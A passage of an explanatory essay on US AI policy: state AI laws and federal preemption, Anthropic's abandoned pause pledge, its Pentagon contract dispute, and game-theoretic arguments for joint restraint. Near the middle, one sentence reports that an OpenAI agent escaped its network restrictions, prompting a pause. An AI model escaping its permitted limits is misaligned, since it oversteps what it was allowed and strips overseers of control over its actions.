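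The same law also weakens a training duty unrelated to the late standards. Companies previously had to "ensure" that staff who work with AI understood it well enough, and now they have to take measures to support that understanding. Lawmakers say the stricter duty was unsuitable for some companies and especially burdensome for small ones. The change applies to companies of every size, not only the small ones for which that burden could justify a lighter duty. A separate rule will still require trained overseers for high-risk systems once it takes effect.

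### Federal pressure on state laws

President Trump's Executive Order 14365, issued in December 2025, directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The Colorado case was the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law under the order, according to the National Law Review. The president cannot cancel a state law himself, so the order depends mainly on lawsuits and political pressure. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that an administration proposal in July 2026 was still criticising Colorado's first law, although the state had already replaced it.

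An AI bill that the administration opposed in Utah failed without a lawsuit. House Bill 286, by the Republican representative Doug Fiefia, would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and would have given whistleblowers a right to sue. On 12 February 2026, the White House told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

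Utah's bill would probably have added little to these companies' costs, because California's SB 53 already imposes similar duties on them with the same 15-day deadline. They would have had to file another form and deal with another regulator, but would have needed few new safety measures. The bill would also have let Utah learn about incidents without depending on California.

Congress can go further and override state laws by statute. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would require frontier developers to report incidents and undergo independent audits. As introduced, it would also stop states from imposing their own risk transparency, audit and incident reporting requirements on those developers, though states could still protect minors. The bill grew out of a draft, opposed by 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, that would have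 frozen many state AI laws for three years.

The bill, which has not passed, would override state laws that are stricter than the federal standard as well as those that are weaker. If the federal law gave companies 15 days to report an incident, California could not adopt the 48-hour deadline that its expert panel recommended. Trahan now wants to override only the weaker state laws. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the change.

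### Anthropic's pledge to pause

A voluntary pledge is easier to weaken than a law because the company that made it can change it alone. In September 2023, Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy in which it promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. A later version allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival reached the same level of capability without adequate protection.

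The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the general promise to pause. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop while its competitors went ahead.

A company that pauses alone falls behind, and a less careful company may still produce the dangerous model a few months later. Alder reasons this way in the lenders' game when it expects Birch to drop review. The argument is serious, but every leading developer can make it, and if they all do, none of them will pause. Anthropic's original pledge was meant partly to encourage rivals to adopt similar ones, and a company that abandons its pledge when rivals don't follow gives them less reason to make their own.

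The new policy replaced the pledge with plans for safety work and regular reports on the risks from Anthropic's models. These may help outsiders judge the company, but they don't stop it from training a model. Companies still stop sometimes, as OpenAI did in September 2026 after an agent escaped its network restrictions, but the 2023 pledge was meant to take effect before an incident.

### The Pentagon as a customer

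Customers can also pressure AI companies to weaken their safety rules. In July 2025, the US Department of Defense gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms barred the department from using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials in a memo to put the words "any lawful use" into the department's AI contracts.

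Anthropic refused to drop its two restrictions. In a statement on 26 February, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that "we cannot in good conscience accede to their request". He said fully autonomous weapons might one day be needed for national defence, but that current AI systems were not reliable enough to control them. Anthropic had offered to work with the department to make the systems more reliable.

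The department said it had no interest in mass surveillance or in weapons that operated without human involvement, but that a supplier should not decide how the military used a lawful tool. This view has a good democratic argument behind it, because voters can remove a government but not Amodei. Commanders also have reason to worry about software whose maker might object during an operation. However, the department's policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not ban autonomous weapons. The department can also rewrite that policy, and a contract that allows any lawful use would not protect against such a change.

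On 27 February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic's revenue was then about $14 billion a year, so losing a $200 million contract would have cost it little. The designation was a much bigger threat because it could lead military contractors to drop Claude too. Anthropic sued, saying it could lose billions of dollars. A federal judge in San Francisco blocked the government's measures on 26 March while the case continued, but on 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under another law.

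OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the order against Anthropic. It said it had kept similar limits, but the clause it published barred its AI from independently directing weapons only where law, regulation or department policy required human control. This limit would shrink if the department relaxed its policy, whereas Anthropic's restriction would have stayed the same.

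As in the lenders' game, the company that refused lost a customer and a rival gained one. But this customer was the government, which could also threaten the rest of the company's business. Anthropic kept its restrictions on the military in the same week that it gave up its pledge to pause, so competition does not affect every commitment equally. Losing one contract did Anthropic far less harm than falling behind in building better models would have.

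### The industry's case

Companies that oppose these rules often have reasonable complaints. One is that some costs are the same for companies of every size. If an impact assessment costs $50,000 a year, a lender that makes a million decisions a year pays five cents per decision, while a small landlord who makes 500 pays $100. The landlord may give up the software or sell to a larger competitor, which would leave tenants with less choice.

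This justifies exempting small companies from assessments or letting them rely on one from the developer. Colorado's 2024 law did both, on certain conditions, for companies with fewer than 50 employees. It still required them to offer an appeal, which makes sense because a company that makes fewer decisions will get fewer appeals. The cost to small companies does not explain why the law that replaced it dropped the assessments for large companies too.

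Another complaint is that states have different rules. The California and Colorado rules both start on 1 January 2027, and *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes their thresholds as "vastly different". If a qualified manager reviews a score before deciding whom to hire, the employer can avoid California's rules on automated decisions but not Colorado's. A company that operates in 20 states might need a separate legal opinion for each before it can use a single hiring program.

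But rules that differ do not necessarily conflict. An employer can usually comply with two states' rules by following the stricter one everywhere, though this costs more. The differences justify common definitions and a single notice that every state accepts, but not a freeze on state laws before Congress has passed a replacement. Colorado has already done some of this by letting lenders use the notice that federal credit law requires, if it also contains the information that Colorado requires.

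The complaint about timing is stronger, because Colorado adopted its rules only about six weeks before they were due to apply. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) writes for the US Chamber of Commerce that companies should have at least 12 months after publication to prepare. The attorney general's office had replied that it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw points out that this statement doesn't bind later decisions or define those words. He also says the state never published an estimate of what the rules would cost.

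He is right that companies cannot plan around an official's stated intentions, and that legislators should know the cost of a rule. A fixed period to prepare would be fair, though 12 months seems long for a law that Colorado passed in May and for duties that companies have expected in some form since 2024. Crenshaw's alternative is to introduce the rules in stages, starting with those that have the greatest effect, such as human review. That would protect people sooner than postponing them all.

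The CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, argues that too many notices would harm the people who most need help. Each notice comes with a right to request human review, so CCIA (2026) expects many requests about minor decisions to take staff away from serious ones such as dismissals. The earlier example supports this, because the five reviewers corrected far more mistakes when they concentrated on doubtful cases. But Colorado's law already excludes low-stakes and routine decisions. The argument justifies a clear line between minor and serious decisions, though it would not excuse a company from reviewing a dismissal.

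Part of the rationale for Executive Order 14365 is foreign competition. If American developers must slow down for audits and Chinese developers do not, a Chinese company could build the most capable models first and sell them around the world. The United States might then depend on AI from a rival country, with no way to inspect it or shut it down.

Foreign competition is a serious concern for frontier models, but it has little to do with decisions about loans or dismissals. A landlord in Denver does not compete with one in Shanghai, and Colorado's law applies to anyone doing business in the state, so a Chinese company selling tenant-screening software there would have the same duties as an American one. Foreign competition might justify keeping the requirements for frontier developers quick and inexpensive to meet, or negotiating similar rules with other countries, but it gives no reason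 to let an American employer refuse to reconsider a dismissal.

### Rules, purchases and joint restraint

The most direct remedy for the lenders' problem is a rule that applies wherever a service is used, regardless of where the company is based. The EU AI Act works this way. Birch would then face the same penalty as Alder if it lent to the same customers. Such a rule works well for lenders and employers, because a regulator can find their local customers or staff. It works less well for an open-weight model downloaded from abroad, although the regulator can still hold the local company using it responsible.

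A federal minimum standard would solve the same problem between states, because no state could attract companies by offering weaker rules. Broadband Breakfast reports that Representative Ted Lieu, who is drafting such a bill, has said he would reject one that prevented states from setting stricter standards. Companies would still have to comply with stricter state laws, but Congress could reduce that burden by creating one incident report and one audit format that all states must accept, while leaving them free to ask for more. A weak federal minimum would do little good, because most states would have to add to it and companies would again face different rules in each state.

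Government buyers can also change the payoffs. Suppose each lender that keeps human review wins a government contract worth 5. If Birch keeps review, Alder earns 15 by keeping it and 14 by dropping it. If Birch drops review, Alder earns 9 by keeping it and 7 by dropping it. Alder now earns more by keeping review whatever Birch does, even without fines. A foreign company that wanted the contract would have to meet the same condition.

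The Pentagon used its buying power to remove limits instead of adding them. A purchasing condition lasts only as long as the buyer wants it, and Hegseth needed only a memo to change the department's contracts. If Congress wants a person to control certain weapons, a statute would be safer because it would bind the department whichever company it bought from.

Companies could also agree to slow down together. Amodei called for this in a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which also proposed independent evaluators inside AI companies and cooperation between countries. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that companies should pace their work, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. Any large developer that doesn't join could have the same role as Birch.

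Such an agreement also depends on how quickly companies notice cheating. Suppose the profits in the lenders' game are quarterly, and Alder secretly drops review. Alder earns 4 more each quarter until Birch notices and drops review too. After that, each earns 7 a quarter, 3 less than if both had kept the agreement. If Birch notices after one quarter, Alder's losses exceed its gain within two more quarters. If Birch takes a year, Alder gains 16 and needs six more quarters to lose it all.

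An AI developer that expects a decisive lead within a year would not be deterred by losses that come later. This makes independent evaluators important, because with enough access and freedom to speak, they could quickly tell rivals whether a company was keeping its promise. US competition law is another obstacle because it restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they produce. Congress could allow a narrow safety agreement under government supervision, which would also make it harder for companies to use a slowdown to keep prices high or shut out smaller competitors.

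### When the pressure reverses

Pressure on legislators can also lead to stronger rules. After the attacks of summer 2026, Governor Newsom revived the shutdown requirement he had vetoed in SB 1047, and members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act.

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, which would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency existed to protect the public. Another bill, still in preparation, would create criminal penalties for AI company employees who disable technical safeguards. Two more would let people sue over hacking by AI agents, which would make careless testing more expensive without requiring a regulator to act. Not every business group wants weaker rules. Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group, has also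 called for mandatory incident reports and for government power to stop the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks.

Opposing the White House on AI did not end Fiefia's career either. Four months after the White House condemned his bill in a letter, he defeated a sitting senator in Utah's Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote. Local issues may have mattered more than AI, but other Republican legislators may conclude that a similar letter would not end their careers.

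In one exit poll from the November 2026 elections, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Because the question combined the two, some of these voters may have been thinking about electricity bills rather than human control of AI. Democrats won both chambers, and Lau and colleagues report that many of them have promised investigations of technology companies. But some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take work away from their own committees.

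None of the federal bills is law yet. In the new Congress, Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, four short of the 60 votes normally needed to end debate on a bill. They will have about 259 seats in the House, short of the 290 votes needed to override a veto if every member votes. Most of these bills will therefore need Republican votes and the signature of a president who has spent the past year trying to stop states from passing similar laws.
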